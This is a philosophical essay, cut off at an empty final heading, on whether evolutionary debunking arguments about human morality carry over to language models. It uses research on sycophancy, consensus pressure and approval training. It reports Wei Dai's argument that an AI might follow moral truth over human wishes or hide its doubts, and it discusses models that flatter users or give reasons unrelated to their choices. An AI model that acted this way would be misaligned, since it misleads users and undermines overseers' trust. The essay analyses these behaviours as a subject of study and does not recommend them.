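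All these experiments measured models' answers. Approval training seems to change the models' internals less. Later training rewired parts of the moral structure in Yu and colleagues' models, but the changes varied between model families. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites research in which further training mostly changed stylistic words, such as discourse markers, rather than the substance of answers.

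Some faults also begin before approval training. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examined the gap between the option a model judges to be right and the option it says it would choose when an incentive favours another. In the base version of OLMo-3, an open model, the incentive widened this gap by 0.017, so approval training can't have created the gap. The effect remained after further training, but the paper does not treat this as a valid before-and-after comparison, because the only format that suits a base model misreads chat models.

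### Pliable verdicts and borrowed reasons

Some researchers have looked for distortion in the behaviour of finished models. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers. They compared the models' answers with those given when the prompt added, without a reason, that experts or most people favoured one option. The favoured option was sometimes the one the test counted as correct and sometimes the other. The models gave 972,000 responses to prompts with this addition.

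On factual questions, strong pressure led the models to correct 40.2 per cent of their wrong answers and abandon 31.8 per cent of their right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 per cent. Kim and Flanigan divided the first rate by the second for each model, and the ratios averaged 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morals. A ratio of 1 means that a model under pressure is as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Telling the models to ignore any consensus roughly halved both moral rates, while asking them to reason step by step raised both to about 51 per cent.

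The result is weaker than it looks because, before any pressure, the models chose the test's answer to the moral questions 50.3 per cent of the time, no better than chance. If a model's right and wrong answers are equally accidental, we should expect it to give up both equally easily. GPT-4o, the best of the nine on factual questions, scored 48.6 per cent on the moral ones, while the smallest model scored 53.4, so the fault may lie in the labels or the format. Kim and Flanigan say that the labels are not objective moral truth. They did not compare models before and after approval training, so the experiment can't show where the pliability came from. They suggest that models learn morality from something like social consensus in the first place, and so treat an appeal to consensus as relevant evidence. That explanation applies to training on prediction as much as to training on approval.

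Models may also learn to give impressive reasons that have little to do with their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* calls this "moral ventriloquism". The researchers presented six dilemmas to 13 models, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife's life, and had other models classify more than 600 responses by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Stages 5 and 6, which involve abstract principles, accounted for 86 per cent of the responses, compared with about 20 per cent among people. About half of people are at stage 4, which concerns rules and social order, but only 10 per cent of the responses were. Each model reasoned at almost the same level on every dilemma.

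Across all the models, reasons usually matched choices. The mismatch was clearest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, which argued at stages 5 and 6 but made choices more typical of stages 3 and 4. This fault differs from sycophancy because no user had pressed the models to argue this way. The researchers attribute it to approval training, saying that raters reward talk of rights, dignity and universal principles.

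That may be right, but the evidence is indirect. The sample included no model trained only on prediction, and the kind of later training made no statistically significant difference to a model's stage (p = 0.065). The researchers call their inference correlational. They also admit a possible circularity, since Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what approval training aims at. Prediction alone could produce the same pattern. The people who write about such dilemmas are disproportionately philosophers, teachers and students who have learnt to argue from principles, so a good predictor of their essays would sound more principled than most people.

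### Could training change an AI's view of metaethics?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI and philosophy, suggests that training could also distort an AI's beliefs about whether there is any moral truth. In *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (December 2025), he claims that nobody has solved metaethics, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about it. If moral realism is true, an AI should probably follow the moral truth where it conflicts with what people want. An AI that gives realism some credence therefore can't be certain that it is right to serve human values.

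Training that makes an AI more firmly committed to human wishes may then suppress the reasoning that leads to such doubts. Dai thinks one plausible result is an AI that adopts a strong form of moral anti-realism, because this fits best with the belief that serving people can't be wrong. He also mentions that the AI might claim to be uncertain without applying that uncertainty to its own values, or might hide its doubts.

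Dai offers this argument without experimental evidence and says he is unsure how much weight to give it. His own discussion shows that the step to anti-realism is not automatic. On one anti-realist view, an AI's real values are those it would reach after full reflection, and these might differ from anyone else's. An AI under pressure to accept human wishes would need a more convenient view, such as that human attitudes alone determine what is right, or that nothing does. A reader of Dai's post replied that developers might avoid the conflict by using one system to study philosophy and another to act for people.

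Raters don't need an opinion about metaethics for this to happen, only a preference for a model that doesn't question its service to them. If a model trained in this way agreed that there are no moral truths independent of our attitudes, its agreement would be no better as evidence than the trained denials of having a mind that Šekrst traced. Dale and Saad are concerned with the opposite influence, in which a debunking argument changes an AI's values. If both are possible, arguments could alter what training instilled, and training could determine which arguments a model finds convincing.

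### When approval is a good guide

Realists can point out that people also approve of good reasons. A rater may prefer an answer because it mentions a victim whom the user forgot, or because it exposes a bad excuse. If people can recognise moral reasons at all, that ability should have some influence on their ratings, and amplifying their preferences would then help. Suppose raters prefer the morally better of two answers in 65 per cent of comparisons. With β at 0.2, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the better one 96 per cent of the time, much as a large jury usually reaches the right verdict by majority vote when each member is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Prediction training can't improve on the writers in this way, since it reproduces their mistakes about as often as they make them.

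Ordinary carelessness by raters wouldn't ruin the training. If half the ratings were coin flips, the overall preference for the better answer would fall from 65 to 57.5 per cent, and the model would still give the better answer about 82 per cent of the time. A bias that many raters share does more harm, because adding more raters won't remove it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how the same person may judge differently under different working conditions. If conditions push many raters the same way, for instance by hurrying them all, the reward model will fit the result as if it were a real preference.

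Raters might also dislike a serious moral error more than they like flattery. Suppose a model has ten agreeable answers to a prompt. Raters prefer nine of them to an honest answer by 55 per cent to 45, but prefer the honest answer to the tenth, which is cruel, by 95 to 5. The honest answer's reward is about 0.11 higher than the average for the agreeable ones, so gentle training would favour honesty. But with β at 0.2, training would nearly eliminate the cruel answer and make the nine mildly flattering ones more common. If the original model was agreeable half the time, the trained model would be agreeable about 71 per cent of the time. Strong optimisation can therefore make a model reflect raters' firmest moral judgements and still make it more flattering.

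If moral truth depends on human attitudes, as constructivists think, then human approval is evidence about morality. But a rater's quick choice between two answers is weak evidence of what they would accept on reflection. Removing the raters isn't obviously better, since *Consistency Is Not Validity* found that training a model on its own judgements of moral arguments left it more pliable.

### Which pressure is worse?

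The answer depends on what we want to know, and four criteria matter most for the transposed argument.

| Criterion | Prediction training | Approval training | Greater problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the concept does it explain? | Most of it, since base models already have organised moral directions | Less, mainly how the model uses the concept in answers | Prediction |
| Does it reward pleasing the listener? | No | Yes, if raters do | Approval |
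| What does it do to a shared bias? | Copies it in proportion | Can enlarge it greatly | Approval |
| How easily can engineers correct it? | They must change the text | They can change the raters, the penalty or the reward | Prediction |

Approval training is a more serious problem than prediction for someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's verdict on her own case. The problem is also easier to demonstrate without assuming answers to moral questions. Vavova thinks debunkers of human morality struggle to find an independent reason to suspect error, but approval training can provide one. If a model defends an act to the person who did it and condemns the same act to the person who suffered it, at least one verdict is wrong on any view that a realist would accept, even if we can't tell which. Shapira and colleagues also found reward models that favour factual mistakes on 30 to 40 per cent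 of their questions. This is a further reason for suspicion, though only by analogy, since those mistakes are factual rather than moral.

The case that approval training distorts moral concepts themselves is weaker, because base models already contain the structure of those concepts. After approval training, a model might sort cruel acts from kind ones just as it did before but be less willing to tell a user that his own act was cruel. That would distort what the model says, but a researcher with a probe might still find the undistorted concept.

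## Do language models inherit the problem through the people who wrote their text?

If moral truth influences a language model at all, it does so through people, whose beliefs affect what they write and which answers they approve. Street's dilemma concerns the link between moral truth and human belief. Training adds a link between human belief and the model, and may lose some of what people got right as well as some of their mistakes.

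### How much accuracy survives copying

Suppose people answer some kind of yes-or-no moral question correctly with probability *r*, and a model gives the same answer as people with probability *a*, which we can call its fidelity. The model is right when people are right and it copies them, and also when people are wrong and it fails to copy them. If it is equally likely to miscopy right and wrong answers, the probability that it is right is

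*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

With *r* at 0.7 and *a* at 0.9, this is 0.63 + 0.03, or 0.66. With *r* at 0.5, it is 0.5 whatever *a* is, because copying a coin flip accurately doesn't make it more likely to be right.

Rearranging the formula as ½ + ½(2*r* − 1)(2*a* − 1) makes the effect of copying clearer. The quantity 2*r* − 1 measures how far people are above chance, from 0 for guessing to 1 for never being wrong. At *r* = 0.7 it is 0.4, and copying with a fidelity of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.8, which leaves 0.32. If engineers then train a second model on the first one's answers with the same fidelity, this figure falls to about 0.26, and the second model is right about 63 per cent of the time.

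| How often people are right | Model with fidelity 0.6 | Model with fidelity 0.9 | Perfect copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 34% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 66% | 70% |
| 90% | 58% | 82% | 90% |

If people's judgments are right only 30 per cent of the time, a careless copy of them is more accurate than a faithful one, because each copying mistake is more likely to remove an error than to introduce one.

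A language model inherits the reliability of the people who wrote its text, whatever that is, along with some copying error. If Street's argument succeeds, realists have no reason to think that *r*, the share of moral questions people get right, is better than chance. A realist who puts *r* at about 90 per cent can use the same formula to conclude that a faithful model is right about 82 per cent of the time. Researchers can measure *a*, the rate at which the model agrees with people, by comparing their answers, but they can't measure *r* without assuming that some moral answers are correct.

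### Does a speaker's defeater reach the hearer?

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice have never heard of evolutionary debunking. If the argument undermines the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text, does it also undermine the belief of a user who knows nothing about it?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, several philosophers who study testimony, or learning from what others tell us, hold that you can learn something from a speaker only if the speaker knows it. On that view, if debunking deprives the people who wrote a model's training text of moral knowledge, a user can't get any from a model that repeats them.

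Jennifer Lackey has offered counterexamples to the view that speakers can pass on only what they know themselves. In one, a biology teacher does not believe in evolution but teaches it accurately because the school board requires her to. Lackey thinks the pupils come to know what they are taught. Robert Audi objects that they are taking the word of someone who would deceive them if keeping her job required it. A language model with no moral beliefs could still pass on what the writers of its training text knew, as the teacher passes on what the board knows. Audi's objection then applies to approval training, because a model that learnt to please raters may give a different answer when that would please them more.

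In another of Lackey's cases, a woman receives strong evidence that her senses are unreliable, but ignores it and goes on telling people, accurately, what she sees. Lackey thinks her hearers can learn from her even though the evidence has deprived her of knowledge. Lackey's opponents reply that if the evidence makes the woman's belief improper, it also makes it improper for her to assert it and for others to rely on her. *In Defence of Transmission* (2015) calls this case the most powerful objection to the view that a speaker's justification can support a listener's belief, but argues that the view can accommodate it.

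Lackey's verdict is attractive because the evidence against the woman's eyesight is misleading and her eyesight is in fact good. If the debunker's premises are true, by contrast, the process that produced the writers' beliefs is unreliable, and a user's ignorance of this doesn't make it reliable. If the premises are false but persuasive, a philosopher who accepts them may lose her justification, while the people who read her earlier essays on cruelty keep theirs. So a writer's unreliability passes to the people who rely on her text, but her evidence that she is unreliable need not. Someone who thinks justification depends only on the hearer's own evidence will add that an uninformed user is justified even if the writers were unreliable, though only until she hears of the argument.

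It makes little difference here whether we call a model's output testimony. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a computer-generated call from a credit card company about suspicious activity on an account. We can gain knowledge from such a call, even if a machine can't perform the speech act of testifying. But somebody, or some detector, must have noticed the activity. Joachim Horvath considers the idea that at least the first link in a chain of testimony needs a source of knowledge other than testimony. In ethics, the first link would be a person who saw for herself that an act was wrong, and the debunker doubts that anyone has done this. Horvath thinks even this condition has exceptions, which he defends with a safety account of knowledge. Realists who think that our core moral beliefs are safe could try to use such exceptions.

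Young children are in a similar position to the uninformed user. Sanford Goldberg suggests that they can gain knowledge from what they hear partly because adults protect them from bad informants. Engineers do something similar when they filter training text and correct a model's answers. They can remove a false claim about vaccines, but they won't notice a moral bias they share with the people who wrote the text.

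### Agreement from a common source

If a model has copied its moral judgments from a person, its agreement with that person is not further evidence that they are right. Suppose you have no idea whether an act is wrong, and someone who is right 70 per cent of the time tells you that it is. Your confidence should rise to 70 per cent. If an independent adviser who is right 66 per cent of the time agrees, the odds become (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.66 / 0.34), or about 4.5 to 1, and your confidence should rise to 82 per cent. A model that reproduces the first person's answers 90 per cent of the time is also right 66 per cent of the time, but its agreement should leave you at 70 per cent. Counting its agreement as further evidence would be like Wittgenstein's example of someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it says is true.

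Real models learn from text written by millions of people, so a model's agreement with you is evidence that many others would give the same answer. How strongly it supports that answer depends on whether those people could all have made the same mistake for the same reason. If natural selection gave all of them a bias, a model's agreement adds almost no evidence beyond a neighbour's. Agreement between models is also weak evidence, because their training texts overlap heavily.

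### What moral benchmarks can measure

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. They found that 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable independently of any reference answer.

The chain explains why a score of this kind can't show whether a model tracks the truth or human opinion. Suppose people are right about 70 per cent of a benchmark's yes-or-no questions and a model gives their answer to 90 per cent. If the model disagrees with people only where they are wrong, it is right on 80 per cent of the questions. If it disagrees only where they are right, it is right on 60 per cent. Either way, it scores 90 for agreement. A model that answered every question correctly would score 70, while one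 that copied every human answer, mistakes included, would score 100.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics*, make a related argument about the Moral Machine, an online game that asks people what a self-driving car should do when an accident is unavoidable. They argue that the answers describe what a particular set of people say they would want, so a model that matches them has matched a sociological fact. They also claim that ethical benchmarks are impossible, partly because researchers who build them assume moral realism without arguing for it. This section needs only the narrower point about the Moral Machine, which holds even if moral realism is true.

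Two problems make the scores even harder to interpret. Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on widely available benchmarks, so a high score may partly reflect memory. They also found only one paper that required models to pick out the morally relevant facts from a raw stream of information. In almost all the others, the scenario writers had already chosen those facts, so human opinion shaped the questions as well as the answer key.

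### The same verdict on different grounds

A model may match human verdicts closely without having copied human moral judgement. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) took 500 short cases from the existing ETHICS benchmark, 100 from each of its parts on commonsense morality, duties, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Three people from a pool of five judged each case and gave their reasons, and the researchers put the same questions to seven models. Three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the human majority between 88.3 and 88.9 per cent of the time. Those three agreed with one another more often (91.2 per cent) than the people did (88.1 per cent).

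The people and the models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one case, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models classified it as morally wrong. In general, people most often classified excuses as "irrelevant" (37.9 per cent), and the three commercial models most often chose "morally wrong" (57 per cent). The models also mentioned promise-keeping much less than people did.

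The difference would matter in a new case, such as one where the driver says that the stolen car has a tag that pays the toll automatically. Someone who asks whether the excuse bears on the duty to pay cash might accept it, but someone who reacts to the theft would still reject it. So a fidelity of 0.89 on familiar questions may not carry over to questions where the two grounds lead to different answers.

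Some of the divergence between models and people is ordinary human disagreement. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between the moral principles that two judges, human or model, cited, where 1 means identical choices. For commonsense cases, the average was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the commercial models. For duties, it was 0.27 between people and 0.24 between people and models, so the models were nearly as close to people as people were to one another. The five annotators were from a broadly Central European background. The researchers do not claim that a model's stated reasons caused its verdicts. There is good evidence that the models cite a narrower range of reasons than people do, but weaker evidence that they have replaced human moral grounds with others.

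### Can a model do better than its sources?

The formula for the chain assumed that a model is equally likely to miscopy right and wrong answers. A model that departed from people mainly where they were wrong could be more accurate than they are, but we would need to explain what would cause that pattern.

One answer is that pooling many opinions can correct individual errors. Suppose 101 judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. The probability that a majority is right is about 98 per cent. A model that has learnt from many writers might have the same advantage, depending on how people use it. If 60 per cent of the writers are right and the model reproduces that split, its most probable answer is the majority's, but an answer drawn at random is right 60 per cent of the time, like a single writer's.

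But writers' errors aren't independent, because writers read the same books and many grew up with the same religion or laws. If the errors of the 101 judges have a correlation of 0.1, the judges are equivalent to roughly 9 independent ones by a standard approximation, and a majority vote of 9 is right only about 73 per cent of the time.

Pooling people's judgments makes a shared bias more damaging on the questions it affects. Suppose the bias lowers each judge's chance of being right from 60 to 40 per cent on one question in five. The majority of 101 independent judges is then right about 98 per cent of the time on the other questions and 2 per cent of the time on the affected ones, or about 79 per cent overall. Adding judges would bring the overall figure closer to 80 per cent but never above it, and would make the majority even more likely to be wrong on the affected questions. Pooling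 therefore works well against carelessness and eccentricity, but evolutionary debunkers are worried about shared bias.

A model may also improve on individual writers by drawing on more ordinary facts. Someone who condemns harming animals that can suffer, but wrongly thinks that fish can't, will reach a better verdict by her own standards if she learns from a model that they can. The correction doesn't test whether those standards are right. Reflection might also correct some of the mistakes in a model's sources by revealing inconsistencies among their opinions, but it would start from those opinions.

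### Would a system without kin or hunger escape some biases?

Local debunking arguments suggest where human errors might lie, so they can help us ask whether a machine would share them. One influential target is speciesism, which gives the interests of humans more weight than the similar interests of other animals. Jaquet argues in *Speciesism and Tribalism* (2022) that the belief that humans matter more is largely a product of tribalism, our evolved tendency to favour members of our own group. People divide humans from animals as sharply as they divide groups of humans from each other, and favour their own side in the same way. The tendency is easy to trigger. In one experiment he describes, researchers randomly split people into two groups and asked them to allocate money. Participants preferred to give their own group less if that kept the other group from getting more.

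Jaquet distrusts this process because it evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth and because it produces many false beliefs, including racist ones. The second reason doesn't depend on any view about evolution, and some of the evidence for it concerns non-moral beliefs. Jaquet cites a study in which applicants with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more interview invitations than equally qualified applicants with black-sounding names. The employers were wrong about who was better qualified, which is a matter of fact. Mistakes like this provide the independent reason to suspect error that Vavova asks for.

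Kahane would ask whether such an argument can stay local, since our whole moral sense may have evolved and also produces many false beliefs. Jaquet replies that the evidence against the whole moral sense is much weaker, because that sense may be part of a broader ability to reason and because most people agree on many moral questions. This reply seems fair for the bias in hiring, but it leaves open which of our opinions about animals come from tribalism.

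A language model has no tribe or relatives, but prediction training rewards it for reproducing what people with tribal loyalties write, so it can acquire their biased opinions without sharing their motives. Researchers can look for the inherited bias by giving a model identical CVs under different names. Dale and Saad suggest that such findings could be used when engineers combine many people's preferences into a goal for an AI system, because preferences thoroughly shaped by beliefs that a debunking argument undermines might not be admissible. Excluding those preferences would help with biases that only some people have, but if nearly everyone has a bias, few people's preferences would be left to combine.

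In *A Debunking Argument against Speciesism* (2019), Jaquet traces the belief that animals matter less to what psychologists call the meat paradox. Most people who eat meat think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, and many ease the discomfort of doing so by deciding that animals' interests don't matter much. A language model doesn't eat, but it can learn this belief from text such as cookery books that never mention the animals' interests. Because it has no appetite of its own to give it a motive to resist, it could respond differently to an argument for vegetarianism. But human raters do have that motive, and training a model on their approval may pass it on.

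A more ambitious local argument would make a machine without kin look like a better moral judge than we are. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012) that evolution casts doubt on egoism and on partiality to our own relatives, but not on universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Natural selection would hardly favour equal concern for strangers, so they credit that principle to reason. Kahane replies in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that the argument is self-defeating. Universal benevolence needs an account of what is good or bad for people, and evolution explains our conviction that suffering is bad at least as well as it explains our love for our children. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits that conviction, and if the conviction can still be defended, the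 same defence may work for partiality.

This affects language models too. People without kin would lack one source of bias, but they would still know what hunger and pain feel like. A system that has never felt either has only people's descriptions of what is bad about them, so it depends on its sources about suffering even more than we depend on one another.

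## Do third-factor explanations work for trained systems?

If you see a fire in someone's fireplace, you can conclude that smoke is coming out of the chimney. Your belief and the smoke don't cause each other, but it is no accident that the belief is true, because the fire explains both. Some moral realists offer third-factor explanations, in which a single further fact connects natural selection, moral belief and moral truth in a similar way. If such an explanation works, realists can accept Street's account of where our values came from and still avoid both horns of her dilemma. A language model might have the same kind of defence if some fact about its training, or about the people who wrote the text it was trained on, could serve as the third factor.

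### Survival, rights and pleasure

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks the strongest challenge to realists is to explain why our normative beliefs correlate with independent normative truths. According to a summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), he notes we usually explain a correlation by showing that one set of facts causes or constitutes the other. Neither option is open to him, because he thinks moral truths have no causal influence and don't depend on our judgements. He instead assumes that survival is at least somewhat good, perhaps only because it makes other good things possible. Natural selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so those beliefs tended to recommend good things.

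In *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, Korman and Locke give an example of this reasoning before criticising it. Feeding your children keeps them alive, so if survival is good, feeding them is good too. Parents who believe this are more likely to feed their children, so natural selection favours the belief. The belief could not easily have been false, and we could not easily have failed to hold it, even though no moral truth influenced anyone.

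Enoch admits that one coincidence remains, since natural selection happened to favour something good. But he has replaced many coincidences with one, and he doubts that evolution could have favoured anything other than survival and reproduction. He adds that the correlation isn't very impressive, because no realist thinks our moral beliefs are always right, so a modest explanation will do. Reasoning can then refine the beliefs we started with. A reader of the blog objected that reflection might develop the quirks of human morality and so take us further from any independent truth. This is close to Street's reason for doubting that reflection can correct evolution's influence.

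In a paper also published in 2010, Erik Wielenberg uses cognitive faculties such as reason as the third factor. According to Moral Apologetics' critical discussion, *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, his first main claim is that natural selection plausibly favoured these faculties because they helped those who had them. His second is that philosophers widely agree that certain faculties guarantee that their possessors have rights, if there are rights at all. Believing that one has rights requires fairly sophisticated faculties. If these are the ones that guarantee rights, anyone who believes she has rights is correct. The argument doesn't show that there are rights, and people can still wrongly deny that others have them, as slaveholders did.

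In *Darwin and Moral Realism* (2011), Skarsaune assumes that pleasure is usually good for us and pain usually bad. Individuals who enjoyed nutritious food, sex and their children's welfare pursued them harder and left more descendants. People also tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good, those judgements are usually true, because natural selection both made the things pleasant and gave us the matching beliefs. Skarsaune accepts that this doesn't explain how all our evaluative beliefs could be true, such as those reflecting our bias against outsiders. But he thinks natural selection influences such beliefs less, since most people he knows reject that bias, while hardly anyone can avoid believing that starving is bad.

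Skarsaune also argues that if the assumption is false, we are wrong to think that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic. Many of our values would then be mistaken whatever natural selection had done, so this consequence is no objection to realism. He concludes that the Darwinian dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about, whether or not the assumption is true.

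### Street on pain

Street anticipated that realists might use pain as an example of a truth independent of our attitudes. On her view, nothing counts as a pain unless the sufferer is inclined to stop it, just as the phrase "Juliet's beloved" applies to Romeo only because Juliet loves him. As evidence that the sensation and the reaction are distinct, she mentions patients who report, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. She then imagines a drug that makes a patient enjoy the sensation of his broken leg. He still has reasons to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it seems implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it. She concludes that realists can't use pain as their example.

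Skarsaune replies that Street fails to distinguish four mental states: disliking a sensation, feeling moved to stop it, believing that one has a reason to stop it, and believing that it is bad. Dislike may well be necessary for pain, but a belief about reasons or value can't be, because animals that lack such concepts can still suffer. Realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel claim that value is independent of what people judge to be good or bad, not that it is independent of what people like and dislike. On their view, someone in agony who judged that her agony wasn't bad would usually be mistaken.

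Skarsaune seems right about this. The patient's drug removes the pain, and the realist can agree that what remains is harmless.

### Bootstrapping

Each of these explanations relies on a moral assumption, but the debunker has called all moral beliefs into question. Street made this objection in later work, and Michelle Dyke has developed it as an objection to bootstrapping, which means using a source to certify itself. In an example from Jonathan Vogel, a driver who has never checked her fuel gauge sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After several weeks of this, she decides that the gauge is reliable, but she would have decided the same about a broken one. A realist who relies on her conviction that survival is good, and then concludes that natural selection gave her true convictions, seems to make the same mistake.

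Korman and Locke think third-factor explanations fail, but not because they beg the question. If we could never rely on a belief that an opponent disputes, meeting one person who doubts everything would leave us with no justified beliefs. If we needed independent evidence for a source before trusting it, we would need further evidence for the source of that evidence, without end. A ban on all circular support would count against our senses too, as Vavova says of a similar demand. There must be some sources we may trust until we have a reason not to, and Korman and Locke see no good reason to exclude moral intuition.

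Korman and Locke argue that realists who use a third factor already have a reason to stop trusting it, because they have conceded that moral facts neither explain our moral beliefs nor result from them. They argue that such a concession defeats a belief directly, even if the believer can show that she could not easily have been wrong. They imagine Jack, who believes that protons cause certain streaks in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. Martians told him so because they liked the sound of the word "proton", and a law of Martian psychology ensured that they would like it. Protons do cause the streaks, as a matter of physical law. Jack could therefore reason that his belief is true and that neither the belief nor the fact could easily have been different. He should still give up the belief once he learns where it came from.

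A third factor wouldn't justify Jack's belief. Suppose he learns in the normal way that someone has fired a proton through the chamber, and concludes without looking that there is a streak. The proton explains both the streak and his belief in it, just as the fire explains both the smoke and the belief in smoke. But he infers the streak from the proton only by relying on what the Martians told him, so he should suspend judgement.

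Realists can answer that Jack has no insight into why protons leave streaks, whereas anyone who thinks about agony can see why it is bad. Korman and Locke's other example makes this answer difficult. Neora finds it clearly and distinctly true that there is an all-powerful deity. She then learns that she lives in a computer simulation whose designers gave every inhabitant this conviction because the simulation would break down without it. The conviction may feel as clear as before, but she no longer has good reason to trust it. Realists could insist that we really do understand why agony is bad, rather than merely feeling that we do, and that its badness helps to explain our belief. That would meet Korman and Locke's demand, but it would also make the third factor unnecessary.

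Korman and Locke don't fully defend their general principle. Facts about tomorrow don't explain our belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, so Korman and Locke need to say which facts count as belonging to the same subject as a belief. They disagree with each other about how serious this problem is. Their examples still limit what a third-factor explanation can do. It can show that a realist who is already entitled to believe that survival is good, or pain bad, should expect natural selection to have given us some true moral beliefs, but it can't give her that entitlement.

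### Is the aim of training good?

Enoch's explanation applies to a model only if its training aims at something good. Even in natural selection, "aim" is a metaphor, and writers on AI disagree about how far to take it. The forum post *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* reports that two textbooks of evolutionary biology don't seem to describe evolution as a process that optimises genetic fitness. Another post, *Have we really forsaken natural selection?*, likens the history of life to the output of a learning algorithm that optimises genes for the number of their future copies. Enoch's explanation doesn't depend on this dispute, because it needs only the claim that natural selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors survive. Training has a more literal aim, since engineers write down its objective.

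Predicting human writing may well be good, because it can make knowledge easier to use, but this wouldn't support the moral verdicts that a model learns. In Enoch's explanation, the belief that feeding children is good leads parents to feed them, which keeps the children alive. The goodness of survival therefore counts in favour of the act that the belief recommends. In prediction training, the loss doesn't depend on anyone acting on the verdict. Suppose a model learns from old novels that a gentleman must accept a challenge to a duel. Its loss falls because the novelists wrote this, whether or not anyone fights. If a low loss is good, then it is good that the model predicts what the novelists wrote, but it doesn't follow that it is good to fight duels.

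Approval training can supply the missing step, at least for advice. Raters who compare two answers to a man with chest pain will probably prefer the one that tells him to call an ambulance, because they know it could save his life. That benefit explains why they approve of the advice, and so why the model gives it. If benefits to people are reasons for acting, it also explains why the advice is correct, which makes it a new third factor. The link between approval and human welfare doesn't require that any moral belief helped our ancestors, but it does require that raters can tell what benefits people.

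Enoch says that a weak correlation is enough, and approval training can strengthen a weak one. Suppose raters prefer the more beneficial of two answers in 55 per cent of comparisons, and β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the original model, is 0.2. A model that initially gave both answers equally often will then give the more beneficial one 73 per cent of the time. But suppose raters also prefer a flattering answer in 65 per cent of comparisons when the benefits are equal, and that the two preferences add up in the reward. If the flattering answer is less beneficial, the model will still give it about 89 per cent of the time. So the link with welfare supports a model's verdicts only where raters don't have a stronger preference for something else.

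Researchers could measure this link by asking people to follow a model's advice, recording how they fare over several months, and comparing the results with the ratings the advice received when it was given. They would have to assume that welfare matters morally, just as Enoch assumes that survival does, but not that the raters were right about any particular case.

Enoch's other reply, that evolution could hardly have aimed at anything else, doesn't carry over to trained systems, because engineers can change the raters or the formula whenever they like. That freedom suggests a different explanation for a good objective, that the engineers wanted a good one and knew what to look for. But this explanation relies on the engineers' moral beliefs, which natural selection influenced as much as anyone else's.

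### Rights and pain at second hand

Wielenberg's explanation is strongest when people form beliefs about their own rights, because having the belief requires the faculties that guarantee its truth. When a model writes "people have rights," the claim is about others, so whatever faculties the model has do not guarantee that it is true.

Some link remains, because the human faculties that give people rights, if rights exist, also enabled people to think and write about them, and the model learnt from that writing. But the model loses the guarantee that its claims about rights are true. If enough writers had claimed that statues have rights, a model would have learnt to repeat this just as readily, even though statues have no faculties that would make it true. The same is true to some extent of a person's beliefs about others. I can't infer that you have rights from my own ability to think about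 them, but I can observe that you reason much as I do.

A model might also write that it has rights itself. If it believed this, the believer and the bearer of the rights would be the same. The faculties that Wielenberg describes are necessary for that belief, so if they also guarantee rights, the belief would be true. But a model without those faculties could learn to write the same sentence from science fiction or a few example dialogues, so we would need evidence other than its output to establish that it had them.

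Skarsaune's explanation applies to a model almost entirely through human text. Natural selection made burns painful, and the pain explains both why burns are bad for people and why people write that they are bad. If a model learns the verdict from this writing, the pain helps explain the model's verdict too. This is one of the more reliable connections between moral truth and a model's verdicts, because almost all writers agree that pain is bad and most of them have felt it. Street's view of pain would make little difference here, because even if a burn is bad only because the sufferer dislikes it, a model can learn from text that sufferers dislike burns.

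The inheritance covers only part of morality. Skarsaune claims only that pleasure and pain explain a large part of our values, and a model also learns the values he doesn't try to vindicate, including people's contempt for outsiders. Prediction training doesn't separate the two kinds, since it rewards a model for reproducing both.

Approval training leads a model to give answers that people enjoy. If pleasure is usually good, those answers are to that extent good for their readers, but that doesn't make them true. The woman who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother may enjoy hearing that she was even if she wasn't. A closer parallel to Skarsaune's explanation would be a system that came to like and dislike some of its own states as a result of training. Training would then have made those states good or bad for the system while also shaping its judgements about them.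 Even if those judgements were true, they would concern the system's own welfare and give us no reason to trust what it said about ours.

### Raters who prize obedience

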